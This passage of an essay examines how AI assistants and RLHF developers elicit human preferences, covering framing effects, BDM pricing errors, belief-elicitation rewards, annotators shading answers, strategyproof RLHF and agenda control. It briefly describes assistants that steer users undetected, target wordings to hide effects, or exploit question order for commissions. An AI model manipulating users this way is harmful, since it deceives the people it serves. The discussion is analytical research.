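The random draw matters because Goldin and Reck's calculation requires comparable groups. An assistant that showed the "save £120" wording mainly to users on tight budgets would produce a gap between the wordings even if the choice of wording had no effect on anyone. With more careful targeting, it could hide a real effect.

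The second questioner could reveal influence from sources other than the approved wordings, such as the assistant's tone or something it said earlier in the conversation. If similar users give the two systems different answers, at least one system is influencing the answers. The systems may share a bias even if the answers match, particularly if one company trained both.

Repeating a question in the same frame and in different frames separates the effect of the frame from ordinary inconsistency. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) illustrates this with language models. Their recommendations disagreed in 7 per cent of comparisons when researchers repeated the same frame, and in 34 per cent when researchers switched between describing the chance of a gain and the chance of a loss. Repeating questions to human users would also show how many of them react against the wording, but Goldin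 and Reck caution that the order in which people see two frames may itself affect their choices.

As an example of the last step, suppose a travel assistant must list either the cheapest or the fastest flights first, according to what most users prefer. If the share who prefer the cheapest first could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, either side could be the majority, so the assistant would let each user pick an order. A range of 55 to 70 per cent would justify listing the cheapest first. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people whose AI agents decide how much they earn. Before concluding that someone would gain from earning less, it requires this to be true under every set of preferences that fits the evidence.

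### Where the bounds give out

The bounds cover only the kinds of influence that the developer has tested, and an assistant that adapts to each user may have much more influence. Suppose ten wordings each win over a different 5 per cent of users. A test of any one wording would show an effect of five percentage points, but an assistant that chose the right wording for each user could win over half of all users.

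The developer could test the whole assistant instead of its wordings. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes a suitable design, although it was meant to show that steering works. The researchers told one version of a shopping assistant to play up one novel's strengths and play down its weaknesses, and gave another version the same instructions for a different novel. A travel company could have one copy of its assistant push users towards cheap flights and another push them towards short ones, then use the results as bounds on the assistant's influence. The bounds would hold only if the copies were at least as persuasive as the assistant in normal use. They would probably be wide, and the company would have to manipulate some of its customers to get them. Restricting the assistant to approved wordings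 would be safer, but would rule out the adaptive follow-up questions that make interviews useful.

Wide bounds are a problem because an assistant usually has to act, and a user whose assistant waits for the bounds to agree may miss both flights. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) makes a related criticism of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which can leave options unranked. It instead uses a specific model of limited attention to recover what people want from their imperfect choices. Its answers are more definite but depend on the model, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish which model of people's mistakes is right.

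A more practical compromise is to demand less certainty when mistakes do little harm. The assistant might rely on the 57 per cent estimate to order a list, which users can easily re-sort, but require agreement before buying a non-refundable ticket. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* observes that behavioural economists have done far more to document bounded rationality than to measure how serious its consequences are, so the developer would need other evidence of how much harm mistakes do.

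Whoever decides which frames are admissible also has considerable power over the result. Extra frames can only widen the range, so an airline that benefits from the current order of the list could demand tests of increasingly slanted wordings until no evidence could justify a change. Or it could find reasons to exclude the wordings under which its tickets do badly.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices that people make when they have misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. A short quiz about the fares could identify similar misunderstandings among an assistant's users. Asking users which wording they would rather go by would not settle which wording to rely on, because that question must also be framed in some way.

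A user can understand both fares and still choose differently because the assistant said "pay extra" for the direct flight. Excluding that wording requires a judgment that it manipulates her, and that judgment can't be based on evidence of misunderstanding. When an exclusion is disputed, Bernheim and Rangel recommend calculating the results with and without the disputed choices, which would at least show whether the dispute affects what the assistant should do.

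## Whether people report accurately when accuracy pays

Experimenters can test whether incentives bring out true values more easily with an item that has a known cash value than with a mug, because nobody knows what a mug is worth to its owner. If people own something they can exchange for $2, and $2 is the most profitable price to state, anyone who understands the procedure should state $2.

### A card worth two dollars

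In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) gave each participant a card that she could cash in for $2 if she kept it, and asked for the lowest price at which she would sell it. Under BDM, a random offer then determined whether she sold the card and for how much.

Drichoutis and colleagues report that only 16.7 per cent of participants came within five cents of the right answer without training. Cason and Plott attribute this to many people mistaking BDM for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price she asks for. A seller who believes this should ask for more than the card is worth, weighing a higher price against a smaller chance of selling. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $6, her best price is $4, halfway between the card's $2 value and the highest offer. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly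 replicated the results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*.

The highest possible offer doesn't affect the correct asking price, but if Cason and Plott are right, people should ask for more when it is higher. Drichoutis and colleagues repeated the task online with 2,575 people, using cards worth $1 or $3 and highest offers of $4, $5 or $6. Raising the highest offer from $4 to $6 raised the average asking price by 42 cents for the $1 card and 46 cents for the $3 card. Both increases would have been $1 if everyone had made the first-price mistake, so the results are consistent with a little under half of people making it.

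But that mistake cannot be the only one. When the highest offer was $4, participants who were certain to be paid for one randomly chosen round asked, on average, about 29 cents too little for the $3 card. Someone who expects to receive her asking price has no reason to ask for less than the card is worth. Some people may have picked a number near the middle of the range. Only 15.5 per cent of all prices were exactly right, even though participants had read worked examples and answered comprehension questions, with their mistakes corrected.

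Cason and Plott use their result to defend standard theory, because a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual preference. This is a good reason to distrust some of the psychologists' evidence, but also a reason to distrust BDM. Misunderstanding does not explain everything, however, since *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports a gap between buying and selling prices even among people who priced a known sum correctly and could calculate their payoffs.

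Weak incentives were probably not the main problem in the online experiment. Small mistakes cost very little under BDM, but people made similar errors when the money was imaginary. Sellers who misunderstand the rules can ask for too much even when they think carefully.

### When explaining the reward makes answers worse

An assistant that plans someone's travel needs to know what she wants and also what she expects, such as how likely she thinks she is to miss a connection. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarised scoring rule, a widely used method of rewarding people for reporting their beliefs honestly. The rule gives more accurate answers a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of a larger payment, so that honesty is best whatever a person's attitude to risk.

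In their experiment, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability, π, that a random draw would select the red one. They then had to report that probability, so the correct answer was already on the screen. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Her overall chance of winning was

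W(q) = π[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − π)(1 − q²).

The slope of W is 2(π − q), so the chance of winning is greatest when q = π. If the true probability of red is 80 per cent, her possible reports include:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

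A report of 70 per cent lowers her chance by five percentage points in the likely case and raises it by 15 in the unlikely one. That can look like a good trade, and it lowers her overall chance by only one point, which costs her eight cents.

The experimenters told every group that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else people knew. Each condition had about 60 students.

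| What participants saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chance of winning for each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same figures and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing people exactly how the rule rewarded them nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra ones were too close to 50 per cent. Another group was not shown the figures at first but saw their chances of winning after each round. With experience they became less accurate, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. One participant explained that answering 50 per cent gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize anyway.

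The calculator helped, which suggests that some people could not combine the two chances. Others may have understood the trade-off and wanted to hedge. When the researchers dropped the question about beliefs and just asked people to choose a pair of winning chances, most still did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

The distortion was large enough to eliminate a research finding. An earlier study had found that men were more confident than women about their performance in an arithmetic contest, and that this partly explained why more men chose to compete. Danz and colleagues found the same when they hid the figures. When they showed the figures, the difference in confidence disappeared from the answers and no longer helped to explain who competed.

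*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre in the original data. A later review by the same team, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. A comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, suggests that methods with better theoretical properties do not always produce better data than simply asking.

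Rewards can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewarded answers were better than unrewarded ones, and incentive-compatible rewards worked better than other kinds. They got their own best results when they offered the prize and told people that honesty was the best policy, but left out the arithmetic. Only one of the 60 people in that group asked for the details afterwards. But people who don't see the details have to trust the questioner's claim that honesty is the best policy.

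### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, looks for procedures in which people can see that honesty is best. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where someone might first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

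In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a woman who values the item at $10 does best to bid $10, for the same reason as under BDM. But a bid of $11 might win the item for $6, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $11 is no better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid and notice that whenever $11 wins at $6, $10 would too.

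In a rising-clock auction, the price goes up until only one bidder remains. If a bidder values the item at $10, quitting at $7 gives her nothing, and staying until $10 cannot leave her worse off. Above $10, staying cannot gain her anything, so she never needs to think about her rivals. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason case by case could still recognise it as best.

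Li compared both kinds of procedure in a laboratory with 144 participants in groups of four. Besides the auctions, they played a game with four cash prizes worth from nothing to $1.25. In one version, everyone submitted a ranked list and a computer gave each player in turn the highest prize left on that player's list. In the other, players took turns picking a prize. He later ran the game once with new participants and prizes twelve times as large.

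| Measure | Sealed bids or ranked lists | Rising clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in auction price, first five rounds | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in auction price, last five rounds | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games that ended in the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
| The same, one game with larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

In the original prize game, 29 per cent of the ranked lists contained a mistake, most often ranking the second-largest prize first. These players could all see which prize was larger, but they probably thought that ranking a smaller one first would improve their chances. Raising the prizes didn't eliminate the mistakes.

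Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, replicated the auction results but questioned Li's explanation. They added formats between the sealed auction and the clock. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result. This kept the rules of a sealed auction, but after the first three rounds it alone accounted for about half of the improvement. Letting people bid live on the clock, which is what makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, added a statistically insignificant 12 per cent. Almost all the rest came from showing bidders how many rivals remained, which should make no difference to an honest bidder.

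The live clock reduced mistakes in the first round, and first answers matter most for an assistant that asks each question once. But that advantage may have come from familiarity, since it was absent in a more unusual auction that followed. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch did not repeat the prize game, so Li's evidence from it still stands.

An assistant could easily turn BDM into an obviously strategyproof question. It would secretly fix a random price and count upwards while the user decided when to drop out. If the count reached the secret price before she dropped out, she would buy at that price. This may help less than the theory implies. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues that found much the same errors in several simpler equivalents of BDM. Showing users what their answer would lead to, as the sealed auction with a clock did, might be just as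 useful.

### Asking people how sure they are

An assistant might also ask how confident a user is in her choice, so that it can repeat the question if she is unsure. But a reward for accurate confidence can change the choice. Suppose a quiz pays £1 for a right answer, then asks the contestant how likely her answer is to be right and rewards accuracy with the binarised scoring rule and a £2 prize. She thinks three of the four options are equally likely and knows that the fourth is wrong. If she picks the fourth and reports a probability of zero, she is certain to win £2. If she picks one of the others and truthfully reports one third, her expected winnings are about £1.89 under the rule's usual quadratic loss.

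| Her plan | Expected from the quiz | Expected from the confidence question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a plausible answer and report 33% | £0.33 | £1.56 | £1.89 |
| Pick the wrong answer and report 0% | £0.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 |

Both reports are honest, but the reward gives her a reason to fail the quiz on purpose. Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, doesn't remove the problem, because her choice in the quiz determines what the confidence question is about.

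Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, work out which questions a researcher can reward without this side effect. Let a be the person's choice, θ the facts she is unsure of, and u(a; θ) her payoff. The researcher asks for her expectation of some quantity X(a; θ). A suitable reward always exists if

X(a; θ) = u(a; θ) + d(θ),

where d can depend on the facts but not on her choice. (Rescaling X is also allowed.) The researcher can then design a BDM-style reward that is largest when her expected payoff is largest, so the same choice is best for both.

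| Question | Can a reward leave the choice undistorted? |
|---|---|
| What payoff do you expect? | Always |
| What would you pay to swap your choice for whichever option turns out best? | Always |
| How likely is it that you chose the best option? | Often not |
| How likely is your score to be above a cutoff, on a test that pays for each right answer? | No |
| How much do you expect your score to improve between two parts of that test? | Yes |

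In the quiz, the chance of being right is also the expected payoff in pounds, so cutting the confidence prize to £1 is enough to make the honest plan best. In most choices, the two don't match. For example, a flight with a tight connection may usually be the best one but occasionally leave a traveller stranded overnight. It then has a high chance of being best but a poor expected result, and a reward for being sure could draw her towards it.

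The arithmetic contest originally had a similar flaw. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank, so someone who expected to do badly could do worse on purpose and confidently guess last place. Pęski and Stewart point out that their condition also matters for instructions. Unless the reward favours both choosing what one thinks best and reporting truthfully, a questioner can't honestly tell people to do both. That instruction is the kind of simple assurance that worked best for Danz and colleagues.

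A travel assistant should ask what a user would pay to exchange her ticket for the one that turns out best, rather than how sure she is. But it can reward her for answering accurately only if it later finds out which ticket was best, which is possible for flights but hardly for careers.

### Showing an AI agent or telling it

All these procedures ask people for a number or a choice, whereas most users tell an AI agent what they want in their own words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether choices or written instructions work better when both carry real rewards. The 267 participants, all US adults, first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices still in view. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

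For each person, the researchers set up two agents, both copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent only her first 13 choices and the other only the prompt she had written. Each agent then predicted her new choices. A random draw decided whether her bonus came from a lottery she had picked or one an agent had picked for her, so she had a reason to choose seriously and to write a useful prompt. The researchers did not mention that they would compare the agents' predictions with her new choices, in case she tried to match the predictions.

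| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with her written prompt | 71% |
| Claude with a prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and prompts is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a decision in 13. It looks larger relative to the improvement over the 65 per cent that Claude scored without knowing anything about the person. Her choices added nine percentage points to that score, and her prompt added six. The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

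Just two choices were as useful as a prompt when the questions were hard. The hard questions included close calls and pairs that often lead people to violate expected utility theory. Two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68 per cent, because nearly everyone answers them alike. An assistant could reasonably ask a new user about two difficult trade-offs before inviting her to describe her tastes.

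Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. The prompts Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices, so text can convey the information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the human ones, and mentioned expected value far more often. But Claude was summarising recorded choices, which is easier than describing one's own tastes, so its success does not show that people could write such prompts with a little help.

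Prompts did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a smaller sum for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger sum to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, which should not change her preference under the theory. For each such pattern in a person's first choices, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices.

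This may be because complicated preferences are hard to describe. It may also be because the test treats a person's later choices as her true preferences. Suppose she writes that she wants the highest average payout, and means it, but keeps choosing the sure sum. An agent that follows her instructions gets a low score for doing what she asked. If, on reflection, she would prefer her written rule, an agent that copied her choices would be copying her mistakes. Karni and Safra's argument is another reason for doubt about these participants, since paying for a randomly chosen decision may affect the choices of people who depart from expected utility. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences can be unclear when her statements and choices differ.

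People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Each participant could choose which agent would act for her, with money at stake. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so they were trying to choose correctly but had the wrong expectations. An assistant therefore can't determine which method suits users by asking whether they would rather describe or demonstrate their preferences.

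### Effort without understanding

Ellis and Huang paid everyone, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse unpaid prompts would have been. Rewards probably make people take a question more seriously, which helps when annotators would otherwise click at random. It helps much less when people have misunderstood the question. The seller who thinks she will receive her asking price has a reason to work out how far above $2 to go, and a student who sees the scoring figures can think hard about how to hedge.

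A questioner can guard against some of this by first asking a question whose answer it already knows. Before an assistant uses BDM to ask what a direct flight is worth to someone, it could ask her to price a £2 voucher. If she asks for £3.50, the assistant should explain the procedure again or use a simpler one, and should not treat her next answer as a preference. If she asks for £2, she has probably understood the rules, but she may still value the flight differently when the assistant describes it as saving six hours.

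## Whether people shade their answers to steer an AI system

A person who understands a question may still answer it falsely to influence what an AI system learns from the answer. Paying her for an honest choice does not rule this out, since she may care more about how the system behaves afterwards than about the money.

### A bargaining game with an AI in training

The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept even $1. But many people reject offers they consider unfair.

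In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked people online to respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. They told some participants that their answers would train an AI, and showed a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. They did not mention training to the control group. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if being told about training had no effect.

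| Experiment | Who would later face the trained AI | People training it | Control group | Offers of $1 to $3 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 110 | 103 | Fewer than in the control group (p = 0.01) |
| 2 | The participant | 127 | 101 | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| 2 | Only other people | 107 | 101 | Fewer (p < 0.001) |

People who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as those who would, so self-interest does not explain the change. In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer $4 offers, which suggests they held the proposer to a higher standard.

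Participants gave up very little money to send this message. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and about 0.6 cents on average. As far as they knew, the AI would learn from all 24 answers. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might put their own earnings first if the stakes were higher.

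*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift in five experiments of roughly 200 to 300 people each. The researchers also invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a new habit.

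It is less clear that people had thought about what they were teaching. The researchers did not ask about motives, and in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool warns that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up, tested this in three experiments by changing the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to proposals that the participants or other people made in a later session. Participants still rejected unfair offers, although a selfish strategist who expected to face the AI would accept every low offer, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers from her later.

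Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence against selfish calculation, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fair treatment would also have rejected those offers.

Many people may not shade their answers. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices but did not read the notice explaining how it would use them. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the notice rejected more, though people who choose to read it may already care more about fairness. Shading is therefore probably less common among ordinary chatbot users, who rarely read such notices, than among annotators, whose job is to train a model.

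### Distorted answers and considered ones

Whether a shaded answer is bad depends on what the developer wants to know. If an AI will propose how to split money, the developer needs to know which proposals people think it should make, and the participants who were training it may have given better evidence of that. If the AI has to predict which offers people will accept, the same answers are misleading, because the AI would predict that people will refuse $3 when many would take it.

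Ratings of chatbot replies can mix these two questions, because an annotator may pick either the reply she would like to receive or the one she thinks a chatbot should give everybody. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite the bargaining experiments as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to instil norms in a model. They suggest treating ratings as survey measurements rather than as observations of stable preferences. A developer could follow this advice by asking annotators separately what they want for themselves and what they want the system to do for others.

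The effect persisted after the AI stopped learning, so even that separation is difficult. If participants had only been sending the AI a message, they should have stopped then. They may have formed a habit, as the researchers believe, or thinking about what to teach may have changed what they were willing to accept. Plott could say that they had discovered how much fairness mattered to them, and a psychologist who thinks people construct preferences could say that mentioning training had made fairness more prominent. In either case, a developer who asks people to train an AI and later asks what they want for themselves may not get the answer they would have given at the start.

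### When annotators disagree

People have a clearer reason to misreport when a developer combines their answers with the answers of people who want something different. Suppose three annotators think a chatbot's medical advice should contain 2, 5 and 8 warnings, and the developer trains it towards the average. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. If the third annotator reports 17 instead, the average is (2 + 5 + 17) / 3 = 8, which is the number she wants.

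The other two can respond by reporting 0, the minimum, but the third annotator can then report 24 and still get an average of 8. When reports have a minimum but no maximum, averaging favours whoever wants the highest number. A scale from 0 to 10 would limit how far one annotator could move the average. The annotators would then report 0, 5 and 10, which also average 5, but the developer would think they disagreed much more than they do.

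The median prevents this, as it did when annotators disagreed about the length of replies. It stays at 5 when the third annotator reports 17. She can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from the 8 she wants.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out a similar solution for preferences in general, dates from the 1970s. It concerns a rule that turns the rankings of two or more voters into a decision, under these conditions:

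- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule always picks a single winner and does not use chance.
- At least three different options can win.

Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win. Every other rule gives someone a reason to lie in some situation. For example, suppose nine annotators vote for their favourite of three replies. Four vote for A, three for B and two for C, so A wins. If C's two voters prefer B to A, they can make B win by voting for it instead.

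Relaxing any one of these conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. So is the median when everyone has one favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it. If chance is allowed, a rule can pick a voter at random and give her what she wants, which is fair in a sense but ignores everyone else.

### The price of strategyproof RLHF

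Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this theorem to annotators who want to influence the final model. In their framework, every reply has measurable features, such as detail or warmth, and each annotator gives each feature a weight. Annotators only choose between replies, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing one kind of reply more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to. A developer who uses the Bradley-Terry formula will then infer a stronger preference. Giving more weight to consistent annotators would therefore reward this exaggeration.

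Kleine Buening and colleagues examine a method that picks the reply with the highest total reward, using cautious estimates of what each annotator wants. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores ½ for each quality, while reply B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for warmth.

| The first annotator's report | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen reply | Her true reward |
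|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | A | ½ |
| Pretends to dislike warmth | 0 + ½ = ½ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | B | ¾ |

Her lie gains her a quarter of a point, and the second annotator loses half a point. Another method, meant to be fair, maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. The same lie can work there too, because it makes her look like the person who would get nothing from reply A.

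The damage can be much greater than this. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers a reply that everyone else finds useless. The reply contains many emoji, but nobody, including her, cares about emoji. If she claims to love them, she can make that reply win and reduce the group's total reward almost to zero.

Making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce the average reward. For example, one of ten annotators might love a reply that the other nine consider worthless, while a second reply is the favourite of those nine and almost as good for the first annotator. If the first annotator is the dictator, the average reward is 0.1, although it could have been almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible reward in the worst case. Collecting more comparisons does not raise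 this bound, and adding annotators lowers it.

Their alternative adds an assumption and accepts a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her choices, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Score each possible model by the lowest reward it could have within the margins of error, and choose the model with the best score.

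The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, the annotators take a separate majority vote on each feature, for more or less of it, and exaggerating does not change a vote. Estimation errors may still let annotators gain by shading their answers, but if the comparisons cover the range of possible models well, the possible gain shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

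This strong assumption fails even in the example of detail and warmth, where the only way to get more detail is to give up all the warmth. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method approaches the best possible reward as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but only if the median weight is close to the average. If 60 annotators mildly like jokes (a weight of +0.1) and 40 hate them (−1), the median is +0.1 but the average is −0.34. The model would then tell as many jokes as possible, and hiring more annotators with the same mix of views would not change that.

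### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Even a single respondent may have a reason to lie if her early answers determine what she is asked later. Paying for one randomly chosen answer gives her a reason to be honest when the questions are fixed, but a system designed to learn quickly will choose each question based on the last answer. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows how a respondent can take advantage of this.

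To adapt one of their examples to the weather, suppose a man thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. An experimenter first offers him a choice between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. If he picks rain, she asks again with a less generous bet on rain, to find out how confident he is. If he picks dry, she asks again with a less generous bet on dry weather. Either way, he bets on rain the second time, and a coin flip decides which of his two bets counts.

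| First answer | Second question | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rain (honest) | 75 cents if it rains, or $1.50 if it stays dry | 61 cents |
| Dry | $1.50 if it rains, or 75 cents if it stays dry | 68 cents |

Lying about the first bet gets the subject much better terms on the second. If the experimenter paid only for the last answer, lying would double his expected winnings, from 52.5 cents to $1.05.

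A common way of measuring attitudes to risk has the same weakness. The experimenter offers a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of $1 or nothing, and raises the sum by 10 cents at a time until the person takes it. She then picks one of the questions at random and carries out the person's choice. If someone who values the gamble at 50 cents accepts the mth offer, her expected payoff in dollars is

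(1/m)(0.1m) + (1 − 1/m)(0.5) = 0.6 − 0.5/m.

Accepting at 50 cents gives her 50 cents on average, and holding out for $1 gives her 55 cents. She loses nothing by refusing, because she plays the gamble if the draw selects an offer she refused.

People generally hold out longer the more they like the gamble, so Echenique and Prasad suggest inferring what the gamble is really worth to someone from the point where she stops. This would not work for anyone who holds out to the end of the list, and it would misjudge an honest person because it assumes she shaded her answers. Their other solution is a payment that depends only on the final decision and makes it best to answer honestly. The experimenter can then halve the range of possible values with each question, and find a value between $0 and $1 to within a cent in about seven questions.

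They extend the approach to people's beliefs about n possible events. With high probability, their algorithm finds an honest person's beliefs to within an error of ε, and leaves nobody able to gain more than τ by lying, after a number of questions that grows no faster than

n^(3/2) · log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

Because ε and τ appear only inside logarithms, demanding much greater accuracy or honesty adds relatively few questions. But for preferences in general, Echenique and Prasad's method can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of things to learn about a person. An assistant could not ask enough questions to learn how someone trades off price, speed, comfort and a dozen other features of a trip this way.

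This kind of gaming also requires some idea of how the questions adapt. Economists explain their procedures to participants because their field forbids deception. Users of an AI assistant rarely get an explanation, but they may learn from experience that turning down the first few hotels it suggests brings better offers.

### Imitating someone else

A respondent may also consistently pretend to be a different type of person. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues study this problem in subsidies for greener choices in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026). A regulator infers each person's type from past behaviour and offers more money to those who need more persuading, so a commuter who would happily take the train has a reason to act like a committed driver.

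Suppose the train is worth £2 a day more to him than driving, and he qualifies for a £1 subsidy whenever he takes it. If he is honest, he gets £3 a day more than he would by always driving. If the regulator took him for a driver, the subsidy would be £4 and each train journey would be worth £6 to him, but he would have to keep driving on some days to look convincing. If he drove on half of them, he would average £3 a day, the same as if he were honest. He would also lose money at the beginning, while he was still convincing the regulator.

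Earlier studies often assumed that people could report a false type and the regulator would believe them. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from imitation, which becomes tighter as the types become harder to tell apart. In that case, people who imitate another type give up what they like without being sure of getting the larger subsidy. This uncertainty also makes the subsidies less accurate for honest people, but it may still help the regulator overall by discouraging imitation.

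Their model concerns choices that people have to live with, whereas a false answer to a question may have no consequences for the person who gives it. The user who tells her travel assistant "cheap" to protect her access to low fares can keep giving that answer indefinitely. If the assistant learned only from her bookings, she would have to take nine-hour flights to give the same impression. An RLHF annotator has no such deterrent, because she can choose the worse of two replies without having to use it.

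## Whether a truthful procedure survives a questioner with a stake

An incentive-compatible procedure makes honesty in the respondent's interest but does not constrain the questioner. It takes the respondent's preferences as given, and the proofs usually assume that whoever runs the procedure will follow its rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out that economists assume participants will cheat whenever they would benefit, but that the auctioneer will keep her promises even when breaking them would be profitable.

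An AI assistant that runs the procedure and earns a commission on some of the options has a reason to cheat. It may not need to break a rule, because it can steer a user who answers every question honestly.

### The order of the questions

Suppose a user has cyclic preferences, and prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A. The assistant asks her to choose between two of the flights, and then between her choice and the third. The order of the questions determines which flight she ends up with:

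| First question | Second question, if she is honest | Final choice, if she is honest | Final choice, if she thinks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | B or A? | A | C |
| A or C? | C or B? | B | A |
| A or B? | A or C? | C | B |

The user in the last column foresees the second question and answers the first with that in mind. She gets a different flight, but the order still determines which one. Paying her to be honest would not help, because she has no favourite flight to report.

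A group can have the same problem even if each member's ranking is consistent. If three friends rank the flights ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A majority vote between any two flights is strategyproof, but whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the winner.

Plott and Michael Levine became interested in this problem as members of a large flying club that had to vote on which aircraft to own, and they went on to study agendas experimentally. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

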